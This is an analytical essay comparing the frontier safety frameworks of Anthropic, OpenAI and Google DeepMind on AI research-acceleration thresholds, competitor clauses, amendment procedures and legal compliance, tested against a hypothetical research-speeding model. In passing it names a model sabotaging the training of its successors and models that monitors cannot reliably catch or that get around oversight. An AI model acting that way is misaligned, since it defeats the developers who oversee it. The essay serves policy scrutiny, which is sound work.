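Reviewers may consider the size of the deployment, evidence about how models at this level tend to behave, and the chance that someone, including the model, will get around the safeguards. Google DeepMind went further here than OpenAI, whose 2025 entry on self-improvement lists only security, and was clearer than Anthropic about when the argument has to be ready.

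The duty has gaps, though. The company doesn't define "large scale". It exempts "further development", so it could keep training a more capable successor while the safety case was unfinished. It promises a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model, but says only that it conducts "aspects" of the assessment at other times. A model used inside the company for six months before release might not get a full assessment until the end of that period.

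The backward-looking threshold also creates a timing problem for the safety case. The safety case is due before large-scale internal deployment, but a model reaches the acceleration level only after someone has used it to speed up research, which in practice means large-scale internal deployment. Read literally, the requirement takes effect too late for the company to meet it. The requirement works for the automation level, but for the acceleration level it depends on the company acting on its own forecast.

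Version 3.0 also dropped the sentence about putting development on hold. It still implies something similar, because a model past a research threshold is acceptable for further development only if its security is adequate. Google DeepMind can show this by meeting the recommended security level or by matching the security that other developers apply to similar models. It introduces these criteria with "if, for example", which suggests there may be other ways too.

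### How firmly Google DeepMind worded each duty

| Duty on AI research | May 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Aiming to" test every sixfold rise in effective compute | "Intend to" test regularly | "Conduct" a risk assessment for the first external release |
| Security | An unassigned list of levels | "Recommend" levels 3 and 4 | "Recommend" levels 3 and 4 |
| Safety case before public release | One option among several | Release "takes place only after" approval | Same |
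| Safety case before large internal use | None | None | Use may "take place only after" approval |
| Halt to development | "Would put on hold", or take other steps | "May involve" a hold | No explicit mention |

Google DeepMind's framework uses its firmest wording for reviews and its weakest for security and pauses. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, ASL-3 security "is required" for a model past its lower research threshold, and OpenAI listed practices it "will require" at High. Google DeepMind recommends a higher level of security than either, but doesn't require it. If the company gave a model that can accelerate AI research level 2 security and judged this adequate, it would be going against its own recommendation without violating its framework.

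A promised review is also worth more if people know who the reviewers are. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve its response to a warning, including an AGI Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Version 3.0 refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

The September text adds one argument against security levels that would substantially slow innovation. The company expects acceleration to come from several models built into its research workflows, so a thief who took one model's weights would get only part of the benefit. That is plausible today, because an AI agent depends a lot on the tools around it. But competitors have their own agents and tools, and someone who stole the weights could presumably plug them into those.

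### Version 3.1 and the internal use that counts

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, appeared on 17 April 2026 and left both research thresholds unchanged. It is the most recent version in the company's list, *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 merged AI research and misalignment into one category and introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

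One of these replaced the first instrumental reasoning level from 2025, with almost the same definition. In version 3.0, the company called its whole approach to misalignment "illustrative only" and said it "may" apply monitoring. It now says it "will" regularly assess any model that reaches the level, and will add safeguards such as monitoring if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. The company also removed the second instrumental reasoning level, which covered models that a monitor can't reliably catch. It listed the merger in the change log but not this removal.

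The log also omits a helpful change to internal deployment. Safety cases are now due before "high-risk" rather than "large scale" internal use. Google DeepMind defines high-risk use as use that could enable severe threats, and gives automating AI research and building internal security systems as examples. If a model had reached a research threshold, ten agents rewriting the company's training code would now be covered despite the small scale, while a million agents summarising staff emails probably would not be, which seems right.

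The acceptance criteria no longer include the words "for example", so they now look like conditions the company has to meet. But if a model sets off a warning and Google DeepMind decides that the model is still far from the capability threshold, the company may now respond by updating the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets the company move the alert threshold after a model has crossed it.

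An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and stronger security for the weapons and cybersecurity thresholds. The new governance section is a single paragraph and names no committee, and the review found it thin. The review also noted that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

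### The October 2026 finding

In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explained why it has two research thresholds. One concern was that AI could advance too fast for human oversight and governance to respond. Google DeepMind traced this and related risks to two abilities, accelerating research and automating it. It expected them to appear together but thought either alone could raise some of the risks.

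Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assessed the model against both the acceleration and automation thresholds. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which keeps the model below the acceleration threshold because that threshold requires progress to have sped up substantially. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. This rules out automation on the stricter reading of "any team". On the looser reading, the result depends on whether any of those components was the whole job of some team.

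Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered the work or contributed to it. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

I think the finding is probably correct, and it is not surprising that AI could write most of the code without progress speeding up. A project can go only as fast as its slowest parts. If AI did a share *p* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. It would go only 11% faster if that share were 10%, twice as fast at 50%, and ten times as fast at 90%. These shares are invented, and researchers also have to wait for chips to run experiments, so the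 numbers are only illustrative.

That curve is a problem for an acceleration threshold because the overall pace rises slowly during the first part of automation and then steeply. Going from 10% to 50% of the work automated adds less than the original pace, while going from 50% to 90% adds eight times the original pace. A developer that waits until progress "has" substantially accelerated may therefore get its first clear signal after the steep rise has begun, with little time left to raise its security from level 3 to level 4.

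In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The rapid improvement is a reason for a threshold based on what a model "can" do, which would apply before research speeds up, while the unreliable measurements are a reason to prefer one based on what a model "has been used" to do, which relies on evidence from real work. Google DeepMind could use both thresholds, as it did in version 2.0, and apply the duties as soon as either is met.

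The threshold also depends on how the company explains its success. Gemini 4 Argon was above trend, and Google DeepMind concluded that AI research tools were not the reason. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its Mythos models in August 2026. More computing power is a good explanation, but AI may also have helped the company use that power well, and nobody outside the company has the data to separate the two effects.

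In an interview that The News International published on 29 November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This differs in emphasis from the October report but doesn't have to contradict it. AI may be keeping the pace steady by supplying gains that researchers would otherwise have struggled to find, or the speed-up may have come with newer models. Under version 2.0, outsiders could at least have asked whether progress was now twice as fast as from 2020 to 2024. The current wording no longer gives any figure for substantial acceleration, so Google DeepMind can call AI a major factor in its progress and still find that no model has reached a threshold.

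## Clauses tied to competitors and the rules for changing a framework

Once a model has reached a threshold, a developer can relax the resulting duty either by applying a clause about what its competitors are doing or by amending the framework. In 2023 Anthropic almost ruled out the first option. By the end of 2025 all three developers had written a competitor clause, and in 2026 Anthropic rebuilt its policy around the argument for such clauses.

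### From "no excuse" to an exception

In its first policy, Anthropic measured the danger of a model against a world without other advanced AI. It accepted that weaker safeguards might be enough later if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it refused to count information available from other companies' language models. If a rival released a model that helped people build weapons, Anthropic's model would still need full safeguards. Anthropic said this rule was meant to avoid a "race to the bottom".

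Anthropic allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", which would not have covered a competitor having a better product. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI itself could help with the defence. In that case, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

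By March 2025 a footnote in the policy contained a very different exception, which reversed a principle of Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. The footnote probably dates from the October 2024 rewrite, because the change log's March entry doesn't include it, but the entry for the October rewrite doesn't include it either.

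To lower the safeguards under the footnote, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Neither condition limited how far it could lower them.

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk in April 2025, with stricter conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that capability area, but only if it meets three conditions:

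1. It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition sets a minimum, but Anthropic's footnote did not. OpenAI also has to show that the rival has already acted, whereas Anthropic could have relied on a forecast.

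But when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any deployment, it also weighs, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. None of the three conditions applies to that judgment, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI's remaining risk look more acceptable without any public acknowledgement.

Google DeepMind's framework had no clause about other developers in May 2024. In February 2025, the company began recommending security levels for the whole field. In September 2025, it wrote that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection", and it kept that sentence in April 2026.

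Google DeepMind can also use rivals' conduct to decide how much security is enough. It may adjust a recommended level if a model's capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It may also judge security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI has to do better than a careless rival. Google DeepMind doesn't promise to announce when it has relied on the comparison.

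| Text | What would allow weaker safeguards | Minimum that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | None stated |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | A rival past a threshold, or about to pass it, without equivalent measures | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A confirmed High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | More protective than the rival |
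| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar models elsewhere with weaker security | Can be the same as other developers' security |

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

In February 2026 Anthropic made the exception the starting point for its framework. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one company paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a collective action problem, because everyone might be safer if all developers held back, but a company that holds back alone falls behind and may achieve nothing. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

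Under the 2025 footnote, Anthropic would have had to identify a rival that was past a threshold or close to it. It no longer needs such a finding, because it now offers its most demanding safeguards as recommendations to the industry. It did keep three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to models past its AI research threshold:

- **If Anthropic is clearly in the lead**, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has one.
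- **If every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures**, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can.
- **If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard** that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two commitments don't cover the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals each have, or will soon have, a model that can replace their research staff. One rival can make a strong argument that its model is safe, and the other can't. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful.

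Anthropic's promise to delay also lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival could therefore end the delay by catching up, even if Anthropic's model was no safer than before. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

Anthropic added a procedural check. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it would add little to that risk, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This check is stronger than the one that applied to the footnote, because the 2025 text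 gave the Trust only a consultative role in policy changes.

### How one exception can justify the next

OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, as saying that competitive pressure governs its decisions, "not safety". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

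This problem can arise without bad motives. Suppose three developers have similar models, and one guards its model at RAND's security level 2 while the others use level 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the second developer could move down to level 3 and still be more protective than the first. The third could then cite two rivals below level 4 and, under a clause like Google DeepMind's, drop directly to level 2. All three would have followed their own rules, but the first developer's weaker security would have led the other two to lower theirs.

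That company may have no framework. According to METR, twenty companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, first agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but at least eight had published no safety policy by December 2025. The 2025 clauses also don't require a company to restore its safeguards if the careless rival improves, so they could stay weakened permanently after a rival's temporary lapse.

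Small marginal risks can also add up to a large one. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The first four together create a risk of about 7.8% (1 − 0.98⁴), and the fifth raises it to about 9.6%. Any of the five can truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points, yet nearly all of the danger would disappear if none of them took the risk. The company that wants to relax its safeguards decides whether two points count as a "meaningful" increase.

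Defenders of these clauses make the serious counterargument that holding firm alone might achieve nothing or make things worse. If a thief can take an equally capable model from a company at security level 2, a second company's move to level 4 does little to stop the thief and slows that company's research. If a developer pauses for a year, a competitor that never intended to pause may end up with the leading model. The public would then face the same danger, and the people most worried about it would have less influence.

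This reply works well against an unconditional promise to stop, but it is much less convincing as a reason to weaken safeguards that take little time, such as logging what models do inside the company, since a developer can keep those and still compete. Anthropic's commitment to copy a rival's better safeguards at similar cost reflects this difference. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between burdensome safeguards and easy ones.

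A company that gives this reply also has good reason to support common, binding rules, because they would remove the competitive disadvantage it fears. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a safety argument and whether the argument was good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their standards, and suggests that independent auditors could do some of this work sooner.

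### When rivals' research is out of sight

AI research automation weakens one argument for these clauses and strengthens another. The marginal risk argument is most plausible for weapons advice, because one model can substitute for another. If a novice can already get dangerous instructions from a rival's public model, a second model with the same knowledge may add little risk.

Sabotage is different because a model corrupting the training of its successors at one company does nothing to reduce the harm from a second model doing the same at another. The two risks add up, much as in the example of the five developers. Theft lies in between, because an equally good model with weaker protection elsewhere makes a company's own security less valuable. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the company with the best research model, which is the one a thief would most want.

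Google DeepMind's criteria follow roughly this pattern. For weapons and other misuse, the company considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when deciding whether its own deployment safeguards are sufficient. For AI research, it leaves out that factor and considers how well the safeguards work and how the model tends to behave. For security, it allows the comparison with rivals in both cases. This is the most sensible treatment of the issue in the three frameworks, although the company doesn't present it as a limit on competitor clauses.

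The argument about falling behind, however, becomes stronger. A company that pauses for three months normally loses three months of progress. If a rival's models have doubled the pace of its research, the rival makes six months of progress at the old rate during the same pause, or fifteen months at the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold. Because better models also speed up the next round of research, the company might never catch up. A promise to halt unilaterally is therefore hardest to keep at the capability level where halting would matter most.

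Companies also can't see much of what they would need to know about their rivals. Anyone can test a dangerous model that a rival releases to the public, but a rival that uses one only for its own research may reveal nothing for months. Its internal monitoring would be even harder for outsiders to judge.

The effect of this ignorance depends on how a company wrote its clause. OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation before it lowers a safeguard, so if it can't find out what a rival is doing, its safeguards should stay as they are. Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about competitors before its promises to delay apply, so without that evidence it has no duty to delay. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information.

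OpenAI's burden of proof is therefore better suited to AI research, although OpenAI's less visible route through "baseline risk" weakens it. Anthropic could have written the reverse rule and committed to delay unless it had strong evidence of a careless competitor close behind. That rule would still have covered the scenario Anthropic fears, but it would have required the company to show that the scenario was real.

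### Who can rewrite the rules

A developer that doesn't want to rely on a competitor clause can change the framework. Anthropic requires the most senior approval.

| Text | Who decides on a change | When the public must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | The board, after consulting the Trust | Before the change takes effect |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | The board, in consultation with the Trust | Before the change takes effect |
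| Anthropic, July 2026 | The board, in consultation with the Trust | On or before the effective date |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | No commitment |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Not stated | "As appropriate", for substantive revisions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 and April 2026 | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version | No commitment |

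Anthropic slightly weakened its promise of notice. It previously had to publish changes before they took effect, and may now publish them on the same day. None of the three companies promises a minimum notice period, though even a week would let staff and outsiders object while the old duty still applied.

Board approval is a modest obstacle if Anthropic wants to drop a duty from its policy, because the board approves revisions often. The company issued version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and version 3.4 on 8 July, or about one new version every five weeks. Many of the edits were small, and some gave outsiders more power, such as the one that let the Trust request an external review.

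The approval rule also covers less than it used to. Many of Anthropic's specific plans are now in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the policy doesn't require a board vote to change them. The Risk Reports describe its current safeguards. Anthropic will either follow those descriptions or report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next Risk Report, which may be up to six months away. In 2025, a comparable change to a required safeguard would have needed board approval and prior publication.

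Companies can also change what a clause means without editing it. In 2025 Anthropic said that where its policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgment of the chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy, and try to clarify the text in the next update. This is a practical rule for a new kind of document, but much of the wording on AI research is ambiguous, so the power to interpret it matters nearly as much as the power to amend it.

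OpenAI's chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, directly or through a delegate, and can make decisions without its participation. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework commits OpenAI to a review at least once a year but not to publishing the new version or a change log. OpenAI published both in 2025, but the log was incomplete. According to Goldman and Kahn, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The change to the testing requirement is not among the log's twelve entries.

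Google DeepMind promised in September 2025 that its framework would be "updated" at least once a year, and in April 2026 it changed the word to "reviewed". The edit is reasonable because a company shouldn't have to rewrite a good rule every year. Neither version requires the company to announce a weaker duty before relying on it.

### What SB 53 and the EU code add

California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If they materially change a framework, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it can help developers show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

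OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every twelve months and to present material updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It also promises to publish a change log, with its reasons, within 30 days of a material update. For the EU code, it promises to draw up and carry out a remediation plan if it finds it isn't keeping its commitments.

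These rules make it harder to break a promise secretly, but they don't stop a company from withdrawing one. Suppose a developer has promised to halt work on a model that fully automates AI research. If it continues without changing the text, it may be violating SB 53. If it first replaces the halt with a weaker safeguard and publishes its reasons within 30 days, it has changed its obligation, and the law doesn't require it to restore the old one. Thirty days is also a long time for such a model, because at the pace OpenAI uses to define Critical self-improvement, a company would produce a new generation of models every four weeks.

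OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond legal requirements. The duty to halt development at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no equivalent duty, though it says that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

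The legal document is broader in one respect, since it covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It includes self-improvement under "loss of control" and doesn't repeat the marginal risk clause. But it applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. It may therefore not cover a model that greatly speeds up research inside the company without evading oversight.

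Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the law does not necessarily require it to keep its promise to delay when it is in the lead.

The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that Google DeepMind hasn't published a separate compliance framework. It tentatively welcomes this and considers the other companies' separation of the two unnecessary. A single document makes it easier to connect a company's safety promises with its legal duties. But a law that requires Google DeepMind to follow its framework doesn't turn the framework's recommended security levels for AI research into requirements.

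## One hypothetical model tested against every version

Suppose a company finishes training a model that completes most engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The model can do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, but not the work of a research team. Once staff use it widely, AI progress runs at 1.6 times its usual pace. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, Anthropic might have had to stop training. Under the 2025 policy, it would have had to protect the weights and write a safety argument. Under the 2026 policy, the model falls below the AI research threshold.

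The comparison rests on a few assumptions:

- The developer's tests find these abilities, and the model crosses no threshold for weapons or cybersecurity.
- The model is the most capable in the world, and its developer has only ordinary security when training ends.
- The developer doesn't rely on a competitor clause.

The result also depends on timing. On day one, the developer has tested the model but nobody has used it for research. By month six, staff have used it long enough for the faster pace of research to be visible.

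### The speed thresholds on one scale

The developers state speed-ups in different units, so a "3x" in one framework can be a lower bar than a "2x" in another. Anthropic's 2025 factors allow a rough conversion. They are 4.2 for computing, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements after the main training run, which together give a 35-fold yearly gain in effective compute. "Overall pace" below means the number of ordinary years of progress made in one year, so a gain of 35² in a year is a pace of 2.

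In May 2024, Google DeepMind gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as its example. Tripling the pace cubes the yearly factor for algorithms, so the total yearly gain becomes 4.2 × 2.8³ × 3, or about 277-fold. This is roughly 35^1.6, so overall progress is about 1.6 times as fast. If improvements after the main training run also count as algorithmic progress, their factor is cubed too. The gain is then 4.2 × 2.8³ × 3³, or about 2,490-fold, and overall progress is about 2.2 times as fast.

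| Threshold | Speed-up as written | Yearly gain in effective compute | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (an ordinary year) | None | 35x | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024, narrow reading | Algorithmic progress, 3x | 277x | 1.6 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024, wide reading | Algorithmic progress, 3x | 2,490x | 2.2 |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Two years of progress in one | 1,225x, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000x | 2 |
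| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | AI progress, 2x | 1,225x | 2 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation in a fifth of the time | About 53 million x | 5 |

Google DeepMind may therefore have raised the threshold when it changed its example from 3x to 2x. The required pace rose from 1.6 to 2 on the narrow reading but fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2, on the wide reading.

OpenAI's enormous figure is the gain from a full year at five times the normal pace, but OpenAI requires that pace for only "several months". Three months would produce about an 85-fold gain (35^1.25). The fivefold pace is still a very high bar, because if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms and later improvements would have to advance 7.7 times as fast as normal to reach it. An overall pace of 1.6 times normal would require them to advance only twice as fast as normal.

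The scale measures "AI progress" as growth in effective compute, although OpenAI counts generations of models. It also treats the three baselines as equal, even though Anthropic's 2025 baseline is 2018 to 2024, Google DeepMind's is 2020 to 2024, and OpenAI's is 2024 alone. If progress in 2024 was faster than average, OpenAI's threshold is even higher.

Anthropic's informal factor of 3 is the least certain input, but it affects the pace much less than it affects the yearly gain. If the true factor were 2, Google DeepMind's 277-fold gain would become 184-fold, and if it were 5, the gain would become 461-fold. The pace would stay between 1.5 and 1.7, because the amount of progress in an ordinary year would change as well. The last column is therefore more reliable than the one before it.

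### What the 1.6x model would trigger

| Version | Threshold crossed? | Action due | Deadline | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Very probably, on self-replication | ASL-3 containment and logging of staff use | Containment before training continues | Whether the test was too cautious |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | Probably High | Harden security; release only a version rated Medium or below | Security by the time the model is High | Whether its research is "fully autonomous", which would make it Critical |
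| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | Level 1, on the narrow reading | "Appropriate" safeguards | Security before the model reaches the level | Which safeguards are appropriate |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Yes, by replacing a junior researcher | ASL-3 security | Before deployment or further training | Whether to require a case about the model's goals |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Probably not | None | None | Whether 1.6x is "substantially" faster |
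| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2, 2025 | AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case | Security before deployment or further training | When the case is due |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Probably High | Security controls | During development | Whether long-range autonomy adds a misalignment report |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Unclear | If crossed, a safety case, with security level 3 recommended | Case before release or large-scale internal use | Whether 1.6x is "substantially" faster |
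| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Unclear | Same as 3.0 | Case before release or high-risk internal use | Same as 3.0 |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4, 2026 | No | Cover the model in Risk Reports | Every three to six months | How much detail outsiders will see |

This model could easily meet the threshold in Anthropic's oldest test, which is passing three of five tasks. It would presumably pass the two that resemble ordinary engineering and AI research, so it would need to pass only one of the other three, which involve hacking and allow ten attempts each. Even if each attempt had only a 5% chance of success, the model would have about a four in five chance of passing at least one of them (1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79). Anthropic would then have had to pause training, because in this example it has only ordinary security.

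That pause could have been long. Anthropic later estimated that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Under the later policy, the company could use faster interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network built only for that purpose. Isolating the weights works for a model that the company can set aside for a few months, but less well for an automated researcher, which needs access to code, data and computing clusters to be useful.

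The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to confirm that a model past AI R&D-4 was "sufficiently far away" from AI R&D-5, which begins at a pace of 2. The 1.6x model has already doubled the pace of research, and another increase of about a third would take it past that threshold. If Anthropic couldn't show that this was far enough, it had to treat the model as past AI R&D-5 and meet a security standard that it hadn't yet written. A cautious reader could therefore apply the AI R&D-5 duties to the 1.6x model immediately.

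OpenAI's result is less certain because its 2025 threshold refers to a mid-career engineer rather than a junior researcher. But OpenAI counts the total help a model gives its staff, and in this hypothetical, research is running at twice its usual pace, the top of the range Zvi guessed.

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind deems any model below all its critical levels acceptable for further development and deployment. The result for this model depends largely on the word "substantially", and the text would let the company decide either way about a 60% increase in pace. If Google DeepMind decides the increase isn't substantial, the AI research section requires nothing; otherwise, the company needs a safety case.

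Google DeepMind can respond earlier if a model reaches an alert threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. It could do the same for the 1.6x model, but it hasn't published a speed at which an alert for AI research would apply.

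The answers are clearest for Anthropic's versions partly because the example uses Anthropic's own terms, such as two-to-eight-hour tasks and entry-level researchers. If the example had described only how much time the model saves each employee, OpenAI's 2025 threshold would have been easier to apply than AI R&D-4.

### The same model at three times the normal pace

Now suppose the model has the same abilities but raises the overall pace threefold, which could happen if thousands of copies worked under very good human direction. Effective compute would grow about 43,000-fold in a year (35³).

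| Version | Threshold at 3x | Change in duties from the 1.6x model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Same as before | None, because the test doesn't measure speed |
| OpenAI beta | Same as before | None, unless the model needs no human direction |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | Level 1 on both readings | "Appropriate" safeguards are now clearly due |
| Anthropic 2.0 | Same threshold, now by both routes | No new requirement, though state-proof security is more strongly expected |
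| Google DeepMind 2.0 | Uplift level 1 | Safety case before general release; security level 3 recommended |
| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2 | AI R&D-5 | Security against states, under a standard not yet written |
| OpenAI 2 | Still High | None, unless OpenAI forecasts that the model will become Critical |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 and 3.1 | Acceleration level 1, almost certainly | Safety case and recommended security level 3 now clearly apply |
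| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4 | Probably crossed | Outside review if the Risk Report has major redactions; possible delays that depend on competitors |

At this pace, OpenAI would produce a new generation of models roughly every seven weeks, compared with about every 20 weeks in 2024. That is well short of the fivefold speed-up in its definition of Critical. OpenAI would therefore have to halt development only if it judged the model to be a superhuman research scientist, and the model probably isn't one because it can't replace a whole team.

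*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* contrasts this fivefold test with Anthropic's twofold test. The 3x model falls between the two, but crossing Anthropic's line doesn't always bring a stricter duty. Under version 2.0, the tripled pace adds no firm requirement because the model had already crossed the only threshold. Anthropic fixed this in March 2025 by splitting the threshold and requiring better security for the faster model. Since February 2026, its framework has included a threshold that only the faster model crosses, but Anthropic describes most of the matching safeguards as company plans or recommendations to the industry.

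Anthropic's July 2026 wording also leaves some room for argument, because a model crosses the threshold only if further acceleration seems likely. If the company expected the pace to settle at three times the old rate, it could conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

### From tests to effects on the company

Under the early versions, most of these duties could begin on day one. Anthropic's 2023 tests, OpenAI's 2023 description of High and the junior-researcher thresholds all concern work a model can do. In 2024 Google DeepMind also asked what a model "could" do if staff used it widely, and counted abilities that foreseeable fine-tuning and better tools would add.

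By late 2025, the result depended more on what had happened by month six. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up progress, and OpenAI's lagging indicator requires several months of evidence. If the speed-up began at once, six months with the 1.6x model would produce almost ten months of ordinary progress, and six months with the 3x model would produce a year and a half. A developer that waited for clear evidence would by then have much more capable models in development.

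The shift isn't complete, because each developer's 2025 framework also kept a test of what a model can do.

Looking at effects also answers a valid criticism. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, found in its November update that many frameworks don't explicitly link capabilities to their possible real-world impact. A score on eight-hour tasks is weak evidence of how much faster a laboratory will work. It would probably be best to use test results to trigger the duties and evidence from real work to correct them. The company would have to show that the tests had exaggerated the danger.

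### From pauses to security and written arguments

Anthropic's 2023 policy would affect the 1.6x model most immediately, by requiring a pause in training if safeguards aren't ready. By 2025 the usual duties were to protect the weights and, at Anthropic and perhaps Google DeepMind, to write an argument that the model was safe enough. Anthropic still required a pause in training, but only if ASL-3 security was missing. OpenAI had a stronger requirement to halt, but neither version of the example model triggers it.

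This makes sense if the new duties control the danger, because a pause is expensive and doesn't by itself make a model safer. But the record on security is discouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that, among their earlier voluntary commitments, AI companies showed the most commitment to measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and the least to securing model weights. The study may have missed some security work, since companies keep much of it secret. Still, all three developers now rely on security promises, which outsiders have had particular trouble confirming.

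An outsider can check whether training has stopped more easily than whether a written argument is sound, especially if the company publishes only a summary. Anthropic's 2025 policy would require an affirmative case for the 1.6x model, while OpenAI's entry on self-improvement wouldn't. A company could satisfy OpenAI's entry with strong security and no evidence about the model's goals.

### If the model never leaves the company

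The differences are largest if the developer uses the model only for its own research. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 version, the developer could have used even the 3x model internally without a safety case, and OpenAI's 2023 limit on releases wouldn't have applied either.

The frameworks also differ on who outside the company would learn about the model. In 2025 Anthropic expected to share test details on an unreleased model with a US government body instead of publishing them. OpenAI promised to publish results for "major deployments" but didn't say whether internal ones counted. Google DeepMind said it would aim to tell governments about a model past a critical level if the model posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. That condition wouldn't apply if the company judged its own safeguards adequate.

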